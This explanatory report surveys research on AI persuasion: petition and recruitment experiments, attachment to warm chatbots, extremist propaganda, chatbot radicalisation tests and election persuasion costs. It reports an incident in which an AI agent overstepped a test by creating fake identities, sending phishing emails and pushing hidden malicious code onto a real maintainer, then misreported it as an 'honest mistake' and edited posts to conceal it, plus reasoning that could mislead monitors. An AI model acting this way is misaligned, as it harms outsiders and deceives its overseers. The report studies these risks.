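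Neither experiment had human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues instead compared their results with earlier randomised trials of petition signing, including some with face-to-face canvassers, and found that the AI's effects were similar or larger in many cases. The comparison is loose because the trials differed widely and the AI's audience was paid to listen. At the study's rate of £12 an hour, seven minutes of listening costs about £1.40, or roughly £7 per extra signature. If each conversation cost five cents to generate, as in the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, the AI would add about 25 cents per signature. Nearly all the expense was in paying people to listen, which street canvassers don't do.

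### Changing minds and getting action

The second experiment compared eight strategies, each with about 1,000 people.

| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Rise in signing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Choose freely among the other seven | 23.7 |
| Planning | Settle when, where and how the person would act | 21.2 |
| Growing commitment | Lead the person from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge | 20.6 |
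| Emotion | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid images | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Identity | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Impact | Show what one person's action achieves | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | Give new evidence about the problem | 16.2 |

With groups of this size, a gap of less than about 4 points between two strategies could easily be due to chance. The combined strategy was therefore not clearly better than planning, but it did beat facts about the issue. Yet the facts instruction was the most effective at changing opinions, both here and in the study of 707 political issues.

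The conversations increased both support for the petitions and signing. The researchers did not find that the strategies that most increased support also most increased signing (r = 0.18 in the second experiment). However, eight strategies are too few to rule out a fairly strong link, and their effects on signing were so similar that random variation could hide one. A related result also suggests that the link is weak. The conditions in which people felt they had learned most changed opinions most (r = 0.85) but did not produce more signatures (r = −0.16).

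This makes it harder to apply the results of the contest with champion debaters to recruitment. The AI's lead in that contest seemed to depend on how many claims it could fit into a conversation, and extra claims may do little to get people to act. The AI did raise more money than professional fundraisers, so it evidently has some advantage in getting people to act, though perhaps for a different reason.

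Opinions moved mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. The analysis was exploratory, but the result fits a familiar distinction in politics between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters. A recruiter could get more from an AI by targeting sympathisers who have never acted on their views. But the petitions came from established organisations, such as Save the Children and the Woodland Trust, and a fringe movement would have fewer sympathisers.

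### A signature is cheaper than work

The first experiment also included a small test of effort. Participants could click on the screen up to 100 times, and each click earned 3p for the organisation behind the petition. People who had talked to the persuasive AI made 2.3 more clicks on average, worth about 7p. Much of this increase came from a petition on child poverty, and without that petition the effect was no longer statistically significant.

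The AI did much better when people only had to leave something as it was. At the end, participants could redirect the money they had raised to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. The conversation made them 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with the original organisation. Clicking a button is a poor stand-in for volunteering because it is dull and solitary. Still, if seven minutes of persuasion adds only two clicks, a large effect on signatures is weak evidence that an AI could get people to volunteer.

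Signing gave the organisations a way to contact people again. The experiments didn't track any later contact, so they can't show how many signatories would have answered a second request.

### Four weeks with the same AI

A recruiter who stays in touch can build a relationship before asking for more. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how attached people become to an AI that seeks a relationship with them. In their main experiment, 2,028 British adults talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and the others discussed public policy.

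The researchers controlled the model's warmth with a steering vector, a pattern they added to or subtracted from its internal activity. Adding the pattern made the model joke, claim feelings and experiences, and express interest in the relationship. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They used five settings, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with 0 leaving the model unchanged.

At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% did. This choice tested attachment without relying on what people said they felt. Those who said goodbye also reported much more sadness about parting than those who didn't (65.6 against 35.9 on a 100-point scale).

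On average, the relationship-seeking design made no significant difference to whether people said goodbye. Goodbyes were most common with a moderately warm model but also fairly common with the coldest one, so the warm and cold settings had about equal rates overall. About 16% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest model felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

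Some people probably said goodbye only out of politeness. In a separate group that had just one conversation, the odds of a goodbye were about half as high. That implies a rate of roughly 28%, so most of the 44% might have occurred without a month of contact. This comparison is uncertain too, because people weren't randomly assigned to the two groups.

Warmth did affect what people reported. Compared with the cold models, the warm ones raised sadness about parting by 6 points and ratings of the AI by about 14 points on a scale from tool to friend. They raised reliance, which included acting on the AI's advice, by only 2.7 points. Talking about emotional topics raised reliance by 8.6 points, so the topic may matter more to a recruiter than the AI's warmth.

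The warm models also lost much of their appeal, going from 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session to 4 points more by the twentieth. Yet participants' sadness about parting from the AI grew over the month, and Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. That combination would be useful to a recruiter, who can keep making requests of someone who keeps coming back.

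But the study measured attachment, and the AI never asked for anything. An attached person may still refuse to join a group or hand out leaflets. The study also had no human partners, so it can't show whether a person who wrote every day would have inspired more attachment. The week-long WhatsApp experiment by Gressel and colleagues combined a relationship with a request and a human comparison, but it had only 22 participants, and the request was to install a free app.

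### Extremist groups and their propaganda

None of these experiments asked anyone to join an organisation. The evidence on membership comes from real groups, and the people who study them most closely are trying to stop terrorism. The UN Security Council's counter-terrorism directorate published a report on terrorist propaganda in September 2026. According to Global Issues' *Terrorist propaganda is outpacing global efforts to stop it, UN report finds* (2026), the directorate found that terrorist groups now use propaganda to recruit, raise money and govern territory. It lists AI as one of several emerging trends, along with gaming platforms, where groups target children and young people.

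Natalia Gherman, head of the UN's counter-terrorism directorate, told the Security Council that AI and automated content were adding speed, scale and precision (Xinhua, *Terrorism becomes more fragmented and diffuse*, 2026). In February, the UN's acting counter-terrorism chief had said that terrorist groups were increasingly using AI to radicalise and recruit people (UN News, 2026). These officials see intelligence that outsiders don't, so their warnings deserve some weight. But their statements describe the groups' methods and don't show that AI has brought in members the groups would not otherwise have gained.

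Most of the official evidence is about making and spreading propaganda, rather than winning recruits. A model that translates a video into ten languages lets a group reach more people. Winning a recruit means answering one person's doubts, keeping their interest and getting them to commit, which is closer to what the persuasion experiments tested.

Extremists were also producing propaganda on a large scale before language models were any good. The UN report traces the shift to "high-volume, multilingual" online material to the Islamic State group (ISIL) in the mid-2010s. Groups such as Al-Shabaab in Somalia also exploit local grievances and use their control of territory to build legitimacy, neither of which a chatbot can create. AI probably makes it cheaper to do what ISIL did with people. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Subrahmanian (2026) similarly expects AI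 to lower the barriers to propaganda and recruitment without transforming terrorism overnight.

A group that let an AI agent recruit for it would still have to check that new members weren't police informers, and the more strangers a persuasive agent brought in, the more checking there would be. This would very likely slow the automation of recruitment, just as the need to launder money limits the automation of fraud.

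### Can a chatbot radicalise someone by itself?

People can also become radicalised without a recruiter. Europol's 2026 report on terrorism found that radicalisation no longer depends on direct contact with established groups, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) argues that officials who look for extremists who use AI could overlook the AI itself as a radicalising influence. Private conversations with a chatbot leave few signs for an investigator to find.

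In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) sent ten chatbots scripted messages expressing antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants, ranging from early curiosity to talk of harmful action, and rated about 1,800 replies. More than half of the mainstream chatbots challenged or redirected the user, but about one in 30 replies from mainstream chatbots was high risk. The high-risk replies more often endorsed a conspiracy theory or a grievance than called for violence.

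Arya, a chatbot from the social network Gab, was the exception, giving high-risk replies to 162 of 180 messages. A movement that wants a chatbot to spread its ideas therefore doesn't have to trick Claude or ChatGPT. Among the mainstream systems, AI companions were riskier than general chatbots, and average risk rose from 1.6 to 2.1 on a five-point scale as conversations went on. Claude was the only model that consistently calmed the conversation down.

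The test used a script instead of real users, so it measured what the chatbots wrote, not whether anyone would have believed it. The script also kept replying to chatbots that kept disagreeing, when a person might have stopped. The experiments on conspiracy beliefs suggest that models can change minds in either direction. According to another analysis from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, the qualities that help chatbots radicalise people should also help them deradicalise people.

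The best-known case of a chatbot encouraging violence is Jaswant Singh Chail's. He entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion on the app Replika, and when he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. But before he began talking to the companion, Chail had applied for military jobs to try to get close to the royal family. The companion encouraged a plan he brought to it, so the case doesn't show a chatbot recruiting someone to a cause.

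Jonathan Hall, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, has warned that chatbots could fuel radicalisation. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, has examined how well the evidence supports his warning. Single cases like Chail's are hard to interpret because nobody can know what the same person would have done without the chatbot. Investigators also see the conversations of people who turned to violence but not those of people a chatbot talked out of it.

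More recent plotters have tended to use AI differently, for help with planning and preparation. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026) reports at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 in which people sought this kind of help from generative AI. A person who asks a chatbot about explosives has usually already chosen a cause, so these plots provide little evidence about whether AI can persuade someone to adopt one.

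### AI personas with followers

Some AI personas have gained a following without a movement behind them. In 2024, Truth Terminal, an AI account on the social network X, attracted a large audience with strange posts about an invented religion. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin, and a cryptocurrency the account promoted reached a market value of hundreds of millions of dollars. Truth Terminal's creator, Andy Ayrey, supervised its posts, so the account was partly a human project. Many buyers of the coin presumably hoped to sell it at a profit, whether or not they believed anything the account wrote.

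In other cases, people seem to recruit for a chatbot persona out of devotion. In 2025, the writer Adele Lopez collected examples of people who, after long conversations with a chatbot, began posting messages on behalf of a persona that had emerged in those conversations. Some shared prompts meant to produce the same persona in other people's chats. They did this unpaid, often believing that the persona was conscious. The posts are good evidence that this happens, but not of how often, since people who ignored such a persona had no reason to post about it. Users may also have steered the chatbot towards the persona themselves.

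The largest public campaign for a model was a response to OpenAI replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested so strongly that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. They had practical as well as emotional reasons to complain, and GPT-4o didn't organise them. The episode shows that attached users will act together to keep a model available, but neither this protest nor the attachment study tested whether an agent could direct that loyalty towards a goal of its own.

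### Hiring people instead of persuading them

An AI agent can also pay people to do things. In a safety test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. Researchers carried out the steps it chose. Since February 2026, a marketplace called RentAHuman has let AI agents advertise jobs for people to do in person. Someone who takes such a job needs to trust that they will be paid, but doesn't have to agree with the job's purpose or even know what it is.

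Paying can be cheaper than persuading. Suppose an agent wants 100 people to stand in a square for an hour. If it pays each of them $30, the crowd costs $3,000. If it relies on persuasion, and one conversation in 100 produces someone who turns up, it needs 10,000 conversations. At five cents each, the model costs only $500, but the agent still has to find 10,000 people who will talk to it. Fewer than 1% of the people who saw Chen and colleagues' offer of a dollar for a chat took it up. At that rate, the agent would have to reach more than a million people and pay out $10,000 for their time. (The $30 and the one in 100 are invented.)

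Persuading people is a better choice than hiring them when the agent already has an audience or needs the same people repeatedly. Paying a crowd for a year would cost far more than paying it for an hour. Hired workers are also less likely to bring friends, and they may report a job that looks criminal.

Some people will do dangerous work for money. Russian intelligence services have used the messaging app Telegram to hire people in Europe for arson and sabotage, including some with no evident commitment to Russia's cause. Humans arranged those jobs, but an AI agent could in principle send the same messages. It would need money, a way to pay without exposing itself, and a way to check that the work was done, and being more persuasive than a human recruiter would not help with any of these.

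## AI agents that deceive people without being told to

In most studies so far, researchers told a model to persuade someone, and often to hide that aim. A criminal can give a model the same instructions. But people also give agents honest jobs, such as selling a product or raising money for a charity. An agent that used deception to do such a job could defraud people without its operator wanting or knowing it.

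In July 2026, agents deceived outsiders without being told to during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise by seven models. In each run, an agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The institute deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In 10 of the runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

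### The software maintainer

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then chose a public software project that it thought one of the machines in the exercise relied on, and whose developers had no link to the test. It submitted a code change containing a hidden attack and created several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The Record reports that Mythos 5 also sent phishing emails to real developers.

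An outside developer examined the code and warned publicly that it was malicious. The agent then called the problem an "honest mistake" and pretended to correct it while trying to add the malicious code again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It also edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It stopped only when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

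The maintainer was not persuaded to accept the code. UK AISI found no real-world harm from any of the runs, though a few lesser actions had limited effects. It adds that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

One failed attempt is little evidence of how persuasive the agent was. Its target could inspect the code, as software maintainers are used to doing, while a person whose online friend recommends an investment has no equally quick way to check the advice. The incident is much better evidence of what the agent was prepared to do. Nobody had approved the identities it invented, unlike those in the Reddit experiment, which researchers had approved.

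The exercise did push the agent towards breaking the rules. Drawing on Anthropic's account, Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that a mistake in the instructions put the intended route off limits in some runs, which made the task very difficult or impossible to solve legitimately. The instructions also didn't forbid tricking people. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, and a person doing the same job would hardly need to be told not to deceive strangers. Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", meaning that the model did not act as its developer intended.

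After another maintainer rejected an agent's contribution to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, the agent published a personal attack on him to coerce him into reversing the decision. Anthropic treats the case as a real-world warning. It happened outside any test, so faulty test instructions can't explain it.

### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas". If it took them for characters in the exercise, the incident might have resulted from a factual mistake rather than a willingness to harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident in a simulator with no internet access.

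An agent on a long task periodically condenses its work into notes and continues from them. The researchers took Mythos 5's notes from just before it submitted the malicious code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no added facts to all 16. The attack rate didn't fall as they added facts, and with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay.

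The researchers also questioned the model directly at the same point. With about four facts added, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm real people and was outside the task. It could draw the right conclusion from its notes, but this didn't change what it did. An explicit section telling it not to attack worked far better, cutting the rate to 3 in 25, though with so few replays the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

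In these figures, the researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, and each replay began with the plan already under way. XenoSpectrum reports that recognising the harm early made attacks less likely, but that models almost never stopped once they had begun. The replays are therefore better evidence of whether Mythos 5 would abandon a deception than of how often it would start one.

Mythos 5 had poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was fictional. It often pointed to a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, but plenty of real developers use one. It also argued that no legitimate exercise would require attacking a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise, which assumes that the attack was required. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave, and every one supported the conclusion that let the task continue.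 They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks, but they lacked the training details to check.

Bad reasoning of this kind can also hide an agent's deception from the people supervising it. In a separate incident at Anthropic, the monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A business that relied on such a monitor to catch a dishonest sales agent could have the same problem.

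### Do newer models deceive less?

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, the researchers built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and ran each of eight models two to five times per challenge. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason that appeared in its written reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
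|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
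| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, mostly because it met or expected obstacles. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone ahead. Opus 4.8's rate is probably an underestimate, since it ran out of room to work in three-quarters of its runs, but it still created a fake identity in 27% of its runs.

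Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that the company thinks improved training may have contributed, while the institute can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models raised it far more often.

Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in only one run out of 300, which gives Anthropic's side some support. Even if it didn't mention a test in that run, its rate across the runs where it didn't mention one must have been low, unless it mentioned a test almost every time. But a model can recognise a test without saying so. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time, though it had raised the idea unasked only 2% of the time. The low rates are encouraging,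 but they can't show how these models would treat a stranger when nothing suggested a test.

GPT-6 Astra's 32%, by contrast, may overstate what it would do to real people, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. Its attacks still went beyond its instructions. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behaviour as evidence of a problem anyway, because models in the real incidents had also claimed that their targets were simulated, and were wrong.

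### Persuasion in ordinary conversation

Outright deception is rare in everyday use of chatbots, but a model could nudge people without anyone asking it to. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for such nudging in simulated conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The conversations started from Reddit requests for information or advice about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge. Another model checked each reply for 40 persuasive techniques.

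Poungpeth and colleagues found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies by models that hadn't been told to persuade, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts. These figures are less alarming than they sound because the list of techniques includes appeals to logic, which appeared in 69% of the models' replies and 23% of the human comments. A doctor who explains why a patient should stop smoking would count as using a persuasive technique. The researchers caution that a message containing a technique isn't necessarily persuasive.

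Length could also account for much of the gap. Suppose that a model's reply is five times as long as a human comment, and that each comment-sized part of it has the same 63.4% chance of containing a technique. The chance that the whole reply contains at least one is then 1 − 0.366⁵, or 99.3%. (The factor of five is invented.)

Human commenters relied more than the models on negative emotion and personal testimony, and sometimes used threats or time pressure, which are standard tools of fraud. The models rarely or never used threats or time pressure. They more often gave evidence, framed an issue in a particular way, or encouraged the person to reflect. When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, encouragement to reflect fell from about 21% of replies to under 4%, and framing became much more common. The audit therefore gives little sign that models behave like con artists by default,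 although the users were simulated and the conversations had nothing to do with getting money.

In conversations about mental health, the models offered encouragement in 53% of replies, compared with 20% overall. Encouragement may be what a distressed person needs, but it could also strengthen a harmful belief or make them depend on the chatbot. The audit can't distinguish these outcomes because no real person read the replies.

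### Agreeing to persuade people of something harmful

A would-be fraudster or recruiter only needs a model that agrees to deceive people when asked, even if it never does so unprompted. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would try to persuade a simulated person in conversations on topics ranging from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and plainly harmful acts, such as joining a terrorist group. Another model judged whether each reply was an attempt to persuade. The researchers ignored whether the attempts would have worked, since a model that tries to recruit for a terrorist group has failed a safety test even if its arguments are bad.

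Many models, including commercial ones, often attempted harmful persuasion, and techniques for getting around safeguards made them more likely to do so. A developer's safeguards can also be stricter about some kinds of harmful persuasion than others. For example, Claude models were among the least likely to write scam messages aimed at older people, but Claude Opus 4.6 readily promoted conspiracy theories.

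### OpenAI's simulated con artist

Developers have mostly tested how well their models can persuade when told to. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays a mark with $100 to spend. The con artist tries to talk the mark into making a donation without arousing suspicion. OpenAI records how often the mark pays and what share of the available money the con artist gets.

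Different models can score highest on the two measures. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5, published in February 2025, the model got a payment in 57% of conversations, more than any other model OpenAI had tested. But a version of the company's deep research system got the largest share of the money, at 21%. GPT-4.5 tended to ask for only two or three dollars, which often worked but brought in little each time.

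Testing on a simulated mark costs little, and nobody loses any money. But the mark has no savings, loneliness or fear of embarrassment, so a method that works on GPT-4o might fail on a person, or the other way round. The test is useful for spotting a sudden change between two models, but a 57% success rate doesn't predict how many people would pay.

OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of the risks in its first Preparedness Framework, its 2023 policy on dangerous capabilities. At the most serious level, a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in April 2025 and said it would address the risk through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

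Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracked only capabilities that could cause severe harm, which it defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a high threshold for fraud. Gallup estimated that Americans lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025, so AI would have to roughly quadruple those losses to add $200 billion in a year. The decision follows from OpenAI's definition, but under that definition the company would also ignore a capability that doubled fraud.

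Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told *Fortune* that the change was a mistake, given how persuasive models were becoming. Investigations of misuse usually start after someone has used the model, and by then a fraud victim may have paid. Tests before release could have let the company strengthen the safeguards.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm would be likely to result. DeepMind said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people, and it treated the threshold as exploratory.

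DeepMind tests its models on human participants, which is a better test of persuasion than a conversation between two models. In its November 2025 report, DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than material without AI but not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and judged that it had not reached the threshold. The stakes in these tests were low, which leaves the same doubt about whether the results apply when someone's savings are at risk.

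The threshold does not quantify a "substantial" change, so much depends on the company's judgement. An automated count of manipulative passages also cannot easily replace the human experiments, because Akbulut and colleagues found in a study of 10,101 participants that the models' use of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much they changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

Neither MakeMePay nor DeepMind's threshold would have detected what Mythos 5 did, because the institute had not told it to deceive anyone. In MakeMePay, the model is told to play a con artist, and DeepMind's threshold concerns people who misuse a model. The institute's 100 scenarios do measure unprompted deception, but the victims are simulated, so the results can't show how many real maintainers would have accepted the code.

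## Voters, campaign chatbots and influence operations

Like a recruiter, a political campaign needs people to act, but it needs one action by a known day, so a change of mind that lasts a week can be enough. Campaigns have also used AI on the public more openly than fraudsters or extremists have, so elections are a good place to compare laboratory results with real events.

### Experiments during three national elections

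Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had people discuss an upcoming election with a model randomly assigned to support one of the two leading candidates. Before and after the conversation, participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 (certain support for one candidate) to 100 (certain support for the other). The conversation took about eight minutes in the American experiment. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

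The table shows the final gap between the two groups. In Canada and Poland, the researchers also tested models they had told to avoid facts and evidence.

| Election | Participants | Gap in preference (points) | 95% interval | Gap without facts (points) | Gap in planned votes (per 100 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 | Not tested | 3.1 for Harris, 2.2 for Trump |
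| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 | 4.2 | 8.4 for Carney, 9.8 for Poilievre |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 | 2.2 | 9.5 for Trzaskowski, 6.3 for Nawrocki |

These gaps aren't comparable with the effects in most other studies, because nobody in these three experiments had a neutral conversation. Each gap combines the effects of persuasion in two opposite directions. If the two Canadian models were equally persuasive, each would have moved people by about 5 points.

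The American effect was probably small because almost everyone already had a firm opinion of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Another experiment by Lin and colleagues fits this explanation. They recruited about 500 people to discuss a Massachusetts ballot question on legalising psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 without a strong view, those who talked to a model arguing for legalisation ended up 22.7 points more favourable to it than those who talked to a model arguing against it. The sample is small, but even the low end of the interval is 17 points. An AI may therefore have more influence on an obscure local question than on a presidential race.

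Some of the American effect came from mobilising supporters. Talking to a model that promoted their own candidate, rather than the opponent, made Harris and Trump supporters about 2 points more likely to say they would vote. The increase was 4 to 5 points among people who weren't already certain to vote. The researchers measured stated intentions and didn't check who voted.

A referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, an earlier version of the article, asked how many people had crossed the midpoint. The figures for planned votes are a partial answer, since they count people who chose a candidate.

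### How much lasted

More than a month after the American experiment, Lin and colleagues asked participants for their preference again and concluded that about a third of the change had lasted. They calculated this by checking whether the people who had moved furthest during the conversation were still furthest from their starting point. This method has more statistical power than comparing the two groups, but it also counts movement that the AI didn't cause, such as second thoughts people would have had anyway.

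Comparing the two groups directly gives a weaker result. The gap between them had shrunk to 26% of its original size, or about three-quarters of a point, which could be due to chance. In planned votes, support for Harris was still 3 points higher among people who had talked to the pro-Harris model, but support for Trump no longer differed between the groups.

### Accuracy on each side

The researchers told the models to be truthful and had another AI model with web access rate each message's accuracy from 0 to 100. The pro-Trump model was much less accurate than the pro-Harris one at first. The researchers' statistical model implies average scores of about 53 for the pro-Trump model and 88 for the pro-Harris model in the opening message, and about 83 and 92 by the fourth. Most of the opening gap also appeared when the researchers had 12 other models write opening messages for the two candidates.

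Part of the difference may come from how the rating model scored opinions. It gave 0 to a passage praising Trump's integrity, partly for bias, but also gave 0 to one praising Harris's openness. To check for political bias, the researchers showed 80 of the ratings to about 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans, who on average agreed with every one. This is somewhat reassuring, but people who have just read a rating and its explanation may be inclined to accept it. The model's scores for 207 news articles also correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.79).

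A campaign that uses a model could therefore spread false claims without asking for them. The less accurate side wasn't clearly less persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News that lies aren't "more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

According to Tadepalli, the effects in the three elections were several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. But Lin and colleagues took the figures for advertisements from earlier experiments with different participants and conditions.

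*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI models with political advertising more directly. Its two experiments, run at Yale University with 19,145 participants, tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the first experiment, some people talked to a model that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition. Others watched a 30 to 60 second advertisement for the policy, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The models raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the advertisement by 13.5.

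The experiment was also meant to include an advertisement against raising the minimum wage, but viewers saw a blank page because of a technical fault. The researchers instead used a figure from their 2025 study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. By this estimate, the models persuaded 13.6 people per hundred and the advertisement 5.9. The second experiment had no advertisement. The claim that models beat professional advertising therefore rests mainly on one advertisement about one policy, though the difference there was far too large to be due to chance.

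In the 2025 study, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about as persuasive as campaign advertisements on three issues. The typical chatbot wrote 281 words per conversation in that study, 614 in the first 2026 experiment and 757 in the second. The increase would fit the finding in the contest with debaters that an AI loses its lead when it has to write less, but the newer models differ in many other ways.

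The Yale experiments also complicate the evidence on facts. Chen, Kalla and Le used the same instruction to give facts and evidence that had worked best in the study of 707 political issues, and found no benefit overall. In the second experiment, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 people per hundred but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. GPT-5 seems to have had a better approach of its own. When told only to persuade, it often urged people to take specific steps, such as calling their representative, and conversations with more of this advice had larger effects. (The researchers didn't assign the advice at random, so it may not be the cause.)

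In Canada and Poland, by contrast, forbidding the models to use facts sharply reduced their effect. Both results could be right if models need some facts to persuade but don't always gain from being told to supply more. The Yale researchers suggest another explanation, that a ban on facts makes a model worse at conversation generally.

### What a persuaded voter costs

A fair comparison of chatbots and advertisements also has to include the cost of reaching people. A campaign can put an advertisement in front of someone who would rather watch something else, but a conversation requires that person's cooperation. Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of each method in 2025:

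cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / share of people reached who are persuaded

In their survey experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video each still had about 5 extra supporters per hundred people after five weeks. For the chatbot, the researchers assumed that the effect would be just as large outside the experiment. They tried three ways of finding people to talk to:

- Recruiting people through the survey platform Prolific cost $2.39 per conversation, or $48 per persuaded voter.
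- An advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered a dollar for a chat cost $2.64 per conversation, or $53 per persuaded voter.
- A Meta advertisement with no payment cost $3.68 per conversation, or $74 per persuaded voter.

The model itself accounted for only about five cents of each conversation, so a cheaper one would hardly change the estimate.

For video advertisements, the researchers assumed that 1% of the effect would remain outside the experiment, where viewers can look away, leaving 0.05 people persuaded per hundred views. At $50 per thousand views, or $0.05 per view, each persuaded voter costs $0.05 / 0.0005 = $100.

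The chatbot's advantage depends on treating the two methods differently. The 1% figure was the lowest guess among 12 surveyed experts, and the median was 14%. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Share of the effect that survives outside the experiment | Cost per persuaded voter, advertisement | Cost per persuaded voter, chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for advertisements, 100% for chatbots (the researchers' assumption) | $100 | $48 to $74 |
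| 14% for advertisements, 100% for chatbots | $7 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% for both | $7 | $341 to $526 |

It's reasonable to discount the chatbot's effect less, since a person who types replies must be paying some attention. But if the median expert is right, the chatbot costs far more than advertisements even with no discount. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a conservative figure for advertisements and may have overstated the chatbot's effect. People who talked to it through Meta seemed less willing to engage than those on Prolific.

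The number of people willing to talk is another limit. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, so conversations with all of them would win about 5,500 votes. Showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would produce an estimated 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and, even with the 1% assumption, win 21,000 votes.

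### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

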